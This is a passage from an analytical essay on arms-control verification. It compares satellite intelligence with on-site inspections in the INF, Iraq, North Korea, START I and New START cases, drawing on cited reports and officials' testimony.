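American intelligence remotely detected suspicious activity as early as 2008, some eight years before Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty, about six years after the first signs. To distinguish the two kinds of test, analysts also had to track both the missile's flight and the launcher it came from, which is harder than finding a silo.

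The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis. Russia first denied that the missile existed. After the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said it complied with the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had tested the missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometers.

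In January 2019, with the United States threatening to withdraw, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly to INF range. In return, it wanted the United States to show that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles of INF range. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. On January 23, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists anyway. Russian officers said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older permitted missile, the 9M728, only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away, as did those of the other NATO countries. They called the event public relations and said that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile could fly.

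They were right on the technical point. A cruise missile's range depends on how much fuel it carries, how efficiently its engine burns it, how much the missile weighs and how it flies. Inspectors cannot determine any of these from the outside of a canister. The extra length might have held a larger warhead, as the Russians said, or more fuel, and Perry had warned in 1977 that a few extra centimeters of fuel tank could double such a missile's range. Opening the canister would have helped only a little. Inspectors would have needed to measure the tanks and study the engine, and even then they could not have been sure that the missile on show matched those in the field. A demonstration flight of 480 kilometers would not have settled the matter either, because any missile can fly less far than its maximum. Proving a longer range required observing a longer flight, which American intelligence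 said it had done years earlier.

Remote sensors were the right tool for detecting this violation because the key evidence was a set of flights. This supports the sceptics, but it does not show that inspection failed, because no inspections were taking place by the mid-2000s. Development began within a few years of the inspectors' departure in 2001, which is consistent with their having deterred Russia until then, but Russia also had other reasons to develop the missile. The Arms Control Association notes that from the mid-2000s Moscow complained that the treaty denied it weapons that neighbors such as China were acquiring, and raised the possibility of leaving. The inspectors of the 1990s had visited former missile bases and watched the gates of a ballistic missile plant, and a new cruise missile did not have to pass through either. If their access had continued and had included the test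 range at Kapustin Yar, where some of the first 9M729s remained after deployment, they might have measured a canister there years before the 2019 display. They would still have needed the flight data to interpret the measurement.

The United States left the treaty on August 2, 2019. Russian officials had said in December 2018 that they were ready to discuss mutual inspections, but three further rounds of talks in 2019 produced nothing.

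## Iraq and North Korea: inspectors at suspected sites, 1991 to 2003

The INF inspections could not settle whether the Soviet Union had hidden missiles at undeclared sites. Iraq and North Korea provide better evidence on that kind of question. Between 1991 and 2003, inspectors entered sites that intelligence agencies had judged suspicious from a distance on three occasions: in Iraq after the Gulf War, at a mountainside in North Korea, and in Iraq again in the months before the American invasion.

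At a declared site, inspectors compare what they see with what they know should be there. To find an undeclared site, they first have to work out where to go and then recognize something its owner has tried to disguise.

Iraq shows how much inspectors can miss if they check only what a country declares. It had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came twice a year to its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Thorne, a former member of the agency's team, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared reactors and stores took up little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi physicists spent the 1980s developing machines to enrich uranium for bombs. They also secretly made a few grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon, with the help of a reactor that the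 IAEA was inspecting. The agency had the power to demand special inspections, but Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors in Iraq in 1991, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it had never used it, and they know of no government that asked it to do so in Iraq.

### Iraq in 1991

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its means of making them, and to let inspectors destroy them all. The IAEA handled the nuclear part with help from a new UN Special Commission. The inspectors had the formal right to enter any site in Iraq and stop all traffic in and out of the site. They also took tips from national intelligence agencies, which had previously been against the IAEA directors' policy. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any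 material usable in a nuclear weapon.

Intelligence agencies had correctly suspected that Iraq was enriching uranium in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, but they had overlooked its main method, electromagnetic separation. In this process, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238. The two kinds land in different collectors, and the uranium-235 can be used in a bomb. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and abandoned them once it had a better process, and most experts assumed nobody would go back to them. But Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, and any research laboratory could buy the parts without an export license.

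The main calutron plant, the center of Iraq's enrichment program, stood at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. During the war, the Americans thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans concluded that the plant must be important and destroyed it without knowing what it was. They also destroyed a site at Ash Sharqat that had identical buildings.

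The first inspectors reached Tarmiya in May 1991. Iraqi officials said the site had made transformers, but its enormous power supply, including a 175-megawatt substation, did not fit that story. The layout also ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The inspectors took photographs and left without a firm answer. While they were in the country, a defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge calutron project. American veterans of the Second World War calutron program then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha, as soon as the team had gone, digging up large discs that looked like parts of magnets.

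Identifying the plant at Tarmiya took overhead images, inspections and a defector's account together. Analysts had misread the images, inspectors had walked through the plant and remained unsure what it was, and the defector might have been lying.

A second team, led by Kay, set out in June to find the discs. Iraqi guards turned it away from a military base at Abu Ghraib and let it in three days later, when the base was empty. On June 28 the team arrived without notice at another base, near Fallujah, but guards again refused to open the gate. Some of the inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks driving out the back. Colleagues raced around the base and photographed the convoy and the magnets it was carrying, while Iraqi security men shot at them. Nine days later, under growing international pressure, Iraq declared three enrichment programs and nearly 400 tonnes of natural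 uranium that it had never reported.

Tarmiya had eight calutrons running when the bombing began and room for 70. At full capacity it could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. It actually produced about 600 grams enriched to an average of 4 percent, whereas bomb material is enriched above 90 percent. Davis and Kay were not sure that Iraq could have made all 70 machines work as designed. But they estimated that the whole nuclear program cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, far more than anyone outside Iraq had expected.

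Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. Inspectors had visited a materials laboratory at Al Atheer that summer and thought it looked suitable for making bomb parts. But they had found almost no documents at any site, because the program's staff kept moving the files. In September, acting on intelligence, a team went at dawn on successive days to two buildings in central Baghdad, one of them across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. The team found design reports, payrolls and purchasing records. Iraqi forces then held the inspectors in the parking lot for four days, during which they read some of the documents to headquarters over the telephone. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna. The documents showed that Iraq had been working on an implosion bomb and linked the work to Al Atheer, and in October Iraq admitted the laboratory's purpose. That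 month the Pentagon also acknowledged that American forces had never attacked a second nuclear site, Al Furat, where Iraq had intended to make centrifuges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991), planners had mistaken it for a general industrial plant.

The tips were not always good. In February 1992 inspectors looked for an alleged underground reactor and found no sign of one. Inspectors also missed things. Davis and Kay noticed in 1992 that the centrifuges Iraq had handed over were cruder than the materials it admitted importing, and they worried that it had a hidden plant. More evidence emerged only in August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons industries, fled the country. Iraq then gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and 17 tonnes of high-strength steel, according to the Institute for Science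 and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. In talks that month, the IAEA also learned that Iraq had begun planning a crash program soon after invading Kuwait, a plan that four years of very intrusive inspections had not uncovered.

### Kumchang-ri in 1999

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised the United States to freeze its nuclear weapons program, centered on Yongbyon, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. On August 17, 1998, the New York Times reported that spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountain near the village of Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon. According to the summary of the story in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), American officials believed that North Korea intended to build a reactor there and a reprocessing plant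 to extract plutonium for bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* estimated that the project would take two to six years to finish.

The officials would not describe all their evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists the amount of excavated soil, dams and a pipeline that might have belonged to a cooling system, and the military construction crew that had built Yongbyon. None of this was specific to a reactor. A week after the first story, Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998) cited a source who said that experts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had once given the highest estimate of Soviet SS-20s, tentatively thought the tunnels might have nothing to do with the nuclear program. Quinones, who had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea,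 was also doubtful in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He knew from his travels that the country put many things underground, and he urged the government to demand an inspection before it drew conclusions.

The United States had no right to an inspection, so it had to bargain. Over four rounds of talks, North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million and up to a million tons of food. American officials said they would not pay for access. In the agreement of March 16, 1999, North Korea invited an American team and the United States offered a project to improve potato growing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. American food aid that year totaled 600,000 tons. Washington called it strictly humanitarian, while NTI describes it as what North Korea accepted in place of cash. It is hard to believe that the food aid was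 unrelated to the inspection, since North Korea was in a famine and the United States badly wanted access.

Fourteen Americans visited the Kumchangni site on May 20–22, 1999. They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed it several times by a route they had chosen. The State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes a large set of tunnels, nearly all bare rock, with no sign that equipment had ever been installed. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* reports the conclusion that the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially the graphite type at Yongbyon, and poorly suited to reprocessing, though North Korea could adapt them with substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the *State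 Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

Sceptics replied that satellites had detected more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit, and that North Korea might have removed equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. Their suspicion was reasonable, since nine months had passed since the newspaper story. But the case against a reactor rested largely on the dimensions of the tunnels, which are much harder to disguise than the removal of equipment. The team did not establish what the tunnels were for. North Korea first said they were for food storage, and later that they were for national security.

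After three days at Kumchang-ri with measuring equipment, inspectors could reject the main suspicion, at least for the tunnels as they stood. The Americans' earlier tour of the Krasnoyarsk radar had only made the more alarming interpretations less likely.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned on November 27, 2002, after the Security Council demanded new inspections. The IAEA again looked for nuclear work, and UNMOVIC, the Special Commission's successor, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. American officials maintained that Iraq had such weapons and was hiding them. Vice President Dick Cheney called inspections "at best useless" shortly before UNMOVIC started work.

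By January 23, 2003, UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency had carried out more than 350 inspections with unfettered access and found no weapons of mass destruction, according to *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003). Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that he would have reported a smoking gun if his teams had found one. On February 5, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite images of what he said were decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* reports that inspectors had already seen the trucks up close, and that they were probably water trucks. It adds that inspectors had, or could probably have obtained, convincing explanations for several other items Powell presented, such as a line of trucks near a suspected biological weapons facility.

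After the United States invaded in March, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more people and time than the inspectors had, and with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. According to the Arms Control Association, it reached essentially the same result as the inspectors. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a review of the government's prewar claims. NTI's chronology quotes a senator's complaint that officials had presented "intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent."

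The Arms Control Association also writes that Iraq apparently gave up certain weapons programs because it feared that inspectors would discover them. If so, this is better evidence of deterrence than the INF Treaty offers, because investigators could search Iraq afterward. But Iraq had also lost a war and was under sanctions, and the association says that nobody can measure how strongly inspections deter.

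### What the inspectors needed from intelligence

| Case | Remote judgment | Finding on the ground | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A suspected centrifuge program; Tarmiya perhaps a centrifuge or missile plant | A large calutron plant, centrifuge work and a bomb design effort | Program underestimated, main method missed |
| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | A reactor or reprocessing plant under construction | Empty tunnels unsuited to either | Real digging, wrong purpose |
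| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Hidden weapons of mass destruction | None found; innocent explanations for some of the evidence | Threat overestimated, though Washington did not accept the correction before the war |

Remote intelligence missed some weapons activity and wrongly pointed to activity elsewhere, and each time people on the ground had information that could correct the error. Inspectors therefore did more than confirm what satellites had shown, but in most of these cases they would not have known where to look without intelligence.

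The earlier formula, which treats inspectors as a second chance to catch cheating, suits a declared base fairly well. In a search for undeclared sites, the chance of success is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the probability of picking the right place and *b* is the probability that inspectors recognize what they find there. If either is close to zero, so is the chance of success. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could hold a secret program, five of them do, and inspectors have time to visit 40. Choosing at random, they have about an 18 percent chance of entering at least one of the five. If intelligence can narrow the list to 100 buildings that include all five, the chance rises to about 93 percent. Good tips therefore make inspectors much more useful, and even a vague tip is worth having if the inspectors are good. Graybeal and Krepon argued in 1988 that inspectors do best when their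 government already has good data, and Iraq in 1991 fits that well. The inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya also improved the intelligence, which then guided the next team.

Few governments would accept inspections on the terms imposed on Iraq in 1991. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council supported the inspectors, yet Iraqi guards still blocked, shot at and detained them. No one could have forced such terms on the Soviet Union, and the United States had backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1987. The inspection at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, is a better example of searching an unwilling but undefeated country. Inspectors got into that one site only after months of bargaining, which gave North Korea ample time to prepare.

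A clean inspection is also harder to draw conclusions from than an incriminating one. The magnets on the trucks proved that Iraq had lied, but empty buildings could not prove that it had no weapons. A clean result should reassure a government more if the inspectors were likely to find any weapons that existed. If officials are 90 percent sure that a country has hidden weapons, and they think inspectors would find them half the time, they should still be about 82 percent sure after a clean search. If they think inspectors would succeed nine times in ten, their confidence should fall to about 47 percent. Someone who considers inspections useless, as Cheney did, has no reason to become less sure after a clean search.

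His view had some basis, since inspectors had missed things that came out only after Kamel fled in 1995. But by February 2003 the inspectors could check some of the specific claims behind Washington's confidence, and they didn't need to search the whole country to check a claim about a truck. Halsted had warned in 1988 that Washington might treat a clean inspection as a sign of better hiding. In 2003 the inspectors asked for more time, but the invasion ended their work.

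## START I: what routine inspections found and the contacts they created, 1994 to 2009

While UN teams were searching Iraq, American and Russian inspectors were routinely inspecting each other's nuclear bases, where nobody disputed that there were missiles. They worked under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1991. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan then inherited the Soviet Union's obligations. The treaty entered into force only on December 5, 1994, and expired fifteen years later.

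Each side had until December 2001 to come down to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Warheads were again counted by a rule. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the next treaty, explains in her 2010 article *New START* that every deployed missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number, even if it carried fewer. The rule could greatly overstate a force. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States declared over 5,900 warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the number deployed below 2,200. START inspectors therefore checked only whether a missile held more reentry vehicles than the rule assigned to its type.

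The treaty allowed each side 28 inspections a year. According to the U.S. Department of State's 2005 report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements*, the United States hosted 30 in 2002 and 30 in 2003, presumably because some kinds of visit did not count toward the quota. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists nine kinds of inspection and three kinds of exhibition, at which the host displayed its weapons.

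Inspections began in March 1995 with a 120-day baseline period. American teams had 65 sites to inspect in the four former Soviet states, and their counterparts had 36 in the United States. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), Brigadier General Gregory Govan, then head of the On-Site Inspection Agency, compared the baseline inspections to establishing the balance in a checkbook, with later visits spot-checking the additions and subtractions.

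Satellites alone could track some of the most important reductions. By the end of November 2001, 158 of the 308 silos for the SS-18 (the RS-20, the largest Soviet missile) were gone. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes that remote intelligence can confirm that silos have been blown up and bombers cut up.

Mobile missiles were harder to check. Each one carried a unique serial number, which inspectors could read and record only from close up. These numbers removed much of the difficulty Perry had seen in checking a numerical limit, since a single missile whose number was not on the declared list would have revealed a violation.

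### The complaints on both sides

The two governments took their complaints to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission in Geneva. The U.S. Department of State described five American complaints in 2005, and later documents describe three Russian ones. In the table, "violation" means that the American government judged something to be a violation, as no third party ruled on any of these cases.

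| Complaint | Could remote intelligence have raised it? | How it ended | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian covers hid how many reentry vehicles a missile carried | No | New procedure for the SS-25 in 2007 | Procedural quarrel |
| Russia stopped inspectors from measuring canisters on mobile launchers | No | Arrangements for the SS-25 and SS-27; still open for the rail-mobile SS-24 in 2005 | Violation of inspection rights |
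| Russia moved new mobile launchers to an undeclared "break-in" area over 60 miles from the factory before reporting them | Probably | Apparently resolved by 2010 | Violation of a reporting rule |
| Russia kept SS-25 launchers outside their permitted areas at two bases during construction work | Probably | Interim inspections, then Russia moved the missiles away | Violation, closed by 2005 |
| Russia did not hand over all the telemetry from some missile tests | Yes | Still open in 2005 | Violation of the data exchange |
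| American covers hid how many reentry vehicles a Trident II submarine missile carried | No | New procedure in 2005 | Procedural quarrel |
| The United States converted five ICBM silos in California for missile-defense interceptors | Probably | Still open in 2009, according to Moscow | Dispute over what the treaty allowed |
| The United States converted B-1 bombers to conventional missions in a way that Moscow thought reversible | Only in part | Still open in 2009, according to Moscow | Dispute over evidence |

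None of these looks like a simple misunderstanding. The disputes over covers come closest, because each government wanted to hide its warheads' design and the other needed only to count them.

START let the host cover its reentry vehicles before inspectors viewed the front of a missile, as long as the covers did not prevent inspectors from counting the vehicles. Some Russian covers were too large to allow this. Some missiles also carried extra covered objects that Russia said were not reentry vehicles. Russia agreed to the use of radiation detectors to show that these objects were not nuclear, which helped in some cases. But START counted reentry vehicles whether or not they were nuclear, so showing that an object was not nuclear did not always resolve whether it was a reentry vehicle.

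The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) sets out the solution for the SS-25, which counted as carrying one warhead. In February 2006 the Russians demonstrated their cover at a base at Vypolzovo, and the two sides recorded four of its dimensions, including a length of 229 centimeters. At later inspections, the inspectors would measure the same four dimensions. Escorts would thread a wire cable through the rear part of the cover so that nobody could take it apart, and the inspectors would seal the cable's ends. The inspectors would then have 15 minutes to look at the covered front section, and would check the seals afterward. If the measurements came within 5 percent of those from Vypolzovo, the report would state that the number of reentry vehicles had been "indirectly confirmed". Presumably a cover of that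 size, fitted in that way, had no room for a second reentry vehicle.

The Americans had caused the same problem with the Trident II and solved it in much the same way. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) describes a demonstration at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia. American personnel measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor, which was 23 or 24 centimeters depending on the configuration. If the distance at a later inspection was within 3 centimeters of that figure, the inspectors would accept that the missile carried no more than eight reentry vehicles. Satellites could not have seen any of this. The inspectors had not found extra warheads on either missile, but they could not fully rule them out until the demonstrations.

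In July 2010, the State Department's next compliance report found that Russia had kept within START's central limits for all fifteen years, but that several complaints were still open when the treaty expired. The unclassified version did not identify them, according to a Washington Post article quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance*. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Russia had kept violating START's provisions until the end, while the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading* (2010), describing the same few sentences, reported that Russia had complied.

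Gottemoeller, then the State Department's head of verification, called the remaining issues minor technical matters. Collina and Crail's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* also reports her as saying that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START's provisions. That cannot be right, because the State Department wrote in 2005 that Russia "continues to violate" the rules on new launchers. Her narrower claim that there was "no history of cheating on the central obligations" fits the public record much better.

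Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican who played a large part in the 2010 debate, still thought that Russia had cheated, at least in spirit, by developing a version of the SS-27 with several warheads. The United States was better able to detect that development with the radars that tracked the flight tests than with inspectors.

### What a clean record can prove

The START record supports Morić and Korda's claim that inspections rarely uncover violations. In fifteen years, no inspector is publicly known to have found a hidden missile or an illegal warhead. Ifft separates technical violations, such as late reports or mistakes by commanders in the field, from material breaches that defeat the purpose of a treaty. Everything in the table is either a technical violation or a dispute about what the treaty meant. Two of the five American complaints, over covers and canisters, were about obstructing inspections,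 so they could not have arisen without inspectors.

Defenders of the inspections reply that successful deterrence would also produce a clean record. Edward Warner, the Pentagon's representative in the New START talks, told senators in 2010 that each side knows the other can "uncover discrepancies between what is reported and what is actually happening," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. That explanation is reasonable, but a government that did not want to cheat would have produced the same record without inspectors.

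Russia probably had little wish to exceed the limits. In December 2001 the four former Soviet states together had 1,136 deployed launchers and 5,518 warheads under the counting rules, which was 464 launchers and 482 warheads below the limits. Govan said in 1995 that both sides were reducing their forces largely for economic reasons. START was a weak test of whether inspections deter cheating, because a country that cannot afford all the weapons it is allowed would gain little by secretly building more.

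The breaches that did occur offer a slightly better test, because inspectors could reach some places and not others. If inspections deterred Russia, it should have broken the rules mainly where inspectors could not go. Three breaches fit that pattern. The break-in area was undeclared, the missing telemetry had nothing to do with visits, and American teams could not inspect the SS-25s outside their permitted areas until the two governments made a special arrangement. But Russian escorts also refused to let inspectors measure canisters at declared sites, which does not fit. Five cases are too few to settle the question, and none involved anything Moscow would have tried hard to hide.

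### Who met whom

Inspectors and escorts had the most contact with each other. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *New START Inspection & Escort 101*, a set of slides from the American inspection agency, describes the routine. An American team gathered at Darmstadt in Germany or Yokota in Japan and flew to a point of entry such as Ulan-Ude, in eastern Russia. There it met its escorts and named the site it would inspect, and the hosts had nine hours to get the team there. At the end, the chiefs of the two teams signed a report on the inspection. The agency that supplied the American inspectors also supplied the escorts for Russian teams in the United States.

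If both sides used their annual quotas of 28, there was about one visit a week somewhere in the two countries. Staff at any one base had much less contact. The former Soviet side had 65 sites at the start, so an average site would have seen Americans about once every two years and four months. Commanders also had a reason to keep contact short, since visits interrupted their work, and Gottemoeller writes that they badly wanted fewer disruptions. Regular contact was therefore limited to a small group of specialists, with very little between the two militaries as a whole.

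Gottemoeller describes the first American teams arguing with their escorts over procedural details for three or four hours while standing knee-deep in snow. Many had never met anyone from the other country's military, and they were formal and sometimes hostile. Over the years, inspectors on both sides adopted the phrase "It's not personal, it's about the treaty," and they came to respect each other's competence.

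Participants make three claims for these contacts: that they gave each side information, that they solved problems quickly, and that they built lasting trust.

The strongest case for these contacts is that they provided information. In Defense One's *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct*, two former directors of the On-Site Inspection Agency write that visits taught them about the other side's "peculiarities, quirks, strengths, and weaknesses." Anyone who watches a crew prepare a missile for inspection will learn something about the crew's training, equipment and perhaps morale. The directors also say that visits can correct worst-case estimates, but they give no example of such a correction or of a weakness they noticed. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes facts needed to judge compliance from those of more general intelligence value. Impressions of maintenance and morale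 belong to the second group, and any government that learned something important would have had good reason not to publish it.

Others did treat the information as important. Just before the first inspections under New START, Kenneth Myers, the head of the successor agency, said the inspectors would need fewer visits partly because they knew Russian systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kyl said in November 2009 that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" when START expired. He had little enthusiasm for the Russians or their compliance record, so his statement is better evidence than former inspectors' praise.

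The claim about speed has less support. Inspectors had no power to settle a disagreement over the treaty. Govan described their job as documenting what they saw, while others decided what it meant. Radiation detectors did resolve some doubts during the visit. But some of the American complaints dated from the treaty's first year, and the two sides had been discussing some of the Russian ones since 1995. The United States was already calling the dispute over Russian covers longstanding in 2003, and the two sides did not agree on the SS-25 procedure until 2007. By comparison, the dispute over Soviet launch-control silos in the 1970s, when there were no inspectors, took about four years to close. The last stage did go fairly quickly. After the two sides had looked at the covers together, they needed nine months to agree on a procedure for the Trident II and fifteen for the SS-25.

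Ifft thinks the trust and openness that came with START I helped the two sides accept fewer inspections in the next treaty, 18 a year instead of 28. He also credits the end of the Cold War and the closing of bases. According to Gottemoeller, the number of facilities open to American inspectors had fallen from 70 to 35, so the quota per facility rose from 0.4 inspections a year to about 0.5, which is hard to see as a sign of greater trust.

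Later events suggest that the trust did not last between governments. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 and suspended New START in 2023, after more than two decades of visits. The inspectors may well have gone on respecting one another, but they did not make these decisions. Their own phrase about the treaty suggests they could do the job without trusting the other government. Both former directors had also led the American liaison mission in East Germany, where officers of the wartime allies observed each other's forces until 1990. They call that work useful, though an American and a French officer died doing it.

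Nearly all of this evidence is testimony from people who took part in inspections and wanted them to continue. Gottemoeller was trying to persuade the Senate to approve a treaty she had negotiated, and the former directors were defending their own agency's work. They knew the subject well, but they were unlikely to dwell on visits that taught them nothing.

### What Moscow gained

By the 1990s Moscow evidently thought that visits to the United States were worthwhile, despite American openness. Inspectors from the former Soviet states came 30 times a year in 2002 and 2003, even though Russia was not a rich country. Govan described the inspections as essentially Russian-led, and said that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had financial reasons not to send their own teams.

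The United States was also less open than it looked. Govan told reporters that some of the 36 sites had until recently been completely closed to ordinary Americans, and in many cases to the press. Not long before, even a visit by the American army or air force to a submarine base had been "anathema." Asked whether the Russians would see things that the American public could not, he said that to some degree they would. Published figures could give Moscow the number of American submarines and missiles, but not what was under the cover of a particular Trident II. Russian inspectors could at least check that it held no more than eight reentry vehicles. In the same November 2009 statement, Kyl said that Russia would also lose information when the treaty ended.

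Moscow probably also benefited indirectly from letting inspectors into Russia. American politicians had demanded effective verification since the 1980s, and without those inspectors they would have been much less willing to accept deep cuts in US forces.

The visits did not settle every Russian concern. In its own report, published in August 2010, the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had never resolved a number of them. The ministry said that the five converted silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California broke the treaty, and that the evidence on the B-1 did not rule out turning the bombers back into nuclear ones. Inspectors can see how a bomber is equipped on the day of the visit, but not what its owner could do to it later. New START's negotiators dealt with the silos by banning any further conversions of that kind.

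## The New START debate and its inspections: deterrence and predictability, 2009 to 2020

START I expired on December 5, 2009, and the last American inspector had to leave Russia by midnight on December 4. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had wanted a successor in place by then, but their negotiators didn't finish until March 2010. The presidents signed New START in Prague on April 8, the US Senate approved it on December 22, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011. For the fourteen months between the treaties, the United States and Russia monitored each other's strategic forces without on-site inspections, as they had in the 1970s.

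### What the United States lost in December 2009

When START lapsed, visits ended and the two governments stopped updating their START declarations, sending START notifications and exchanging telemetry. American monitors left the missile plant at Votkinsk after more than 20 years there. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2010), a senator who supported the new treaty said the United States had "essentially gone black." That was an exaggeration, because American satellites and radars were still working.

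General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the American nuclear forces, told senators that without the treaty "we have to guess or, through other national technical means, estimate" what Russia had. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee quotes him in *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), its report recommending approval. Underestimating Russian forces might lead the United States to build too small a force, while overestimating them would mean paying for weapons it did not need. In June 2010 testimony quoted by the Arms Control Association (2010), Chilton added that the United States would "rapidly lose insight" into Russian forces and that its own planning would become more complex and costly.

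James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, spoke only about the treaty's intelligence value. "We're better off with it," he said, as quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011). Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty would provide important insights into the size and composition of the Russian forces. But in 1992, as director of central intelligence, he had told the Senate that American agencies would have difficulty counting Russian warheads and spare mobile missiles even under START I.

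These officials all served an administration that wanted the treaty approved, so agreement from an opponent is better evidence. Senator Kit Bond of Missouri, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, decided to vote against New START after reviewing the classified material. He still agreed that "as a general proposition" the United States could monitor Russia better with the treaty than without it, though he thought the improvement might be small in some important respects.

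The fourteen-month gap cannot show who was right. Declarations and inspections stopped and resumed together, so their effects are hard to separate. START's limits had also expired, so Russia had fewer rules to break, and the knowledge the United States had built up over fifteen years would not have gone badly out of date in that time.

### The critics' case

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It dropped START's counting rule for missiles and counted the reentry vehicles actually on them. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although an American bomber could carry a dozen or more.

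Bond's *New START Treaty*, a Senate speech of November 18, 2010, attacked the treaty's new way of counting warheads. Under START, American satellites could count most of the launchers, and analysts could multiply by the number of warheads the counting rule assigned to each type. Under New START, any missile could carry any number, and "no satellite can tell us how many warheads are loaded on missiles," Bond said. The United States would therefore have to rely on ten warhead inspections a year, which sampled only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. Russia had obstructed such inspections under START with its oversized covers, and Bond expected the same behavior to do more damage now that the warhead limit depended on inspections.

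He also objected that if inspectors found a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared, they would know the declaration was false but not whether Russia had exceeded the 1,550-warhead limit. He argued that Moscow could always make some excuse for one missile.

Other critics compared the number of visits. In the Congressional Record (2010) for December 19, Senator James Inhofe contrasts 600 inspections over fifteen years of START, or 40 a year, with 180 over ten years of New START, or 18 a year. His figure of 600 must include visits outside START's annual quota of 28, which would have allowed only 420. Supporters replied that each of the ten main inspections under New START covered what had taken two under START, so 18 visits were equivalent to 28 earlier ones. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there would be almost twice as many inspections per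 facility as before. His claim is true only if those ten visits count double; otherwise the increase was much smaller.

Amending the treaty to allow more inspections would have meant reopening negotiations with Russia, and the treaty's supporters warned that this would probably lead to no inspections at all. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with the quota still at 18 inspections a year.

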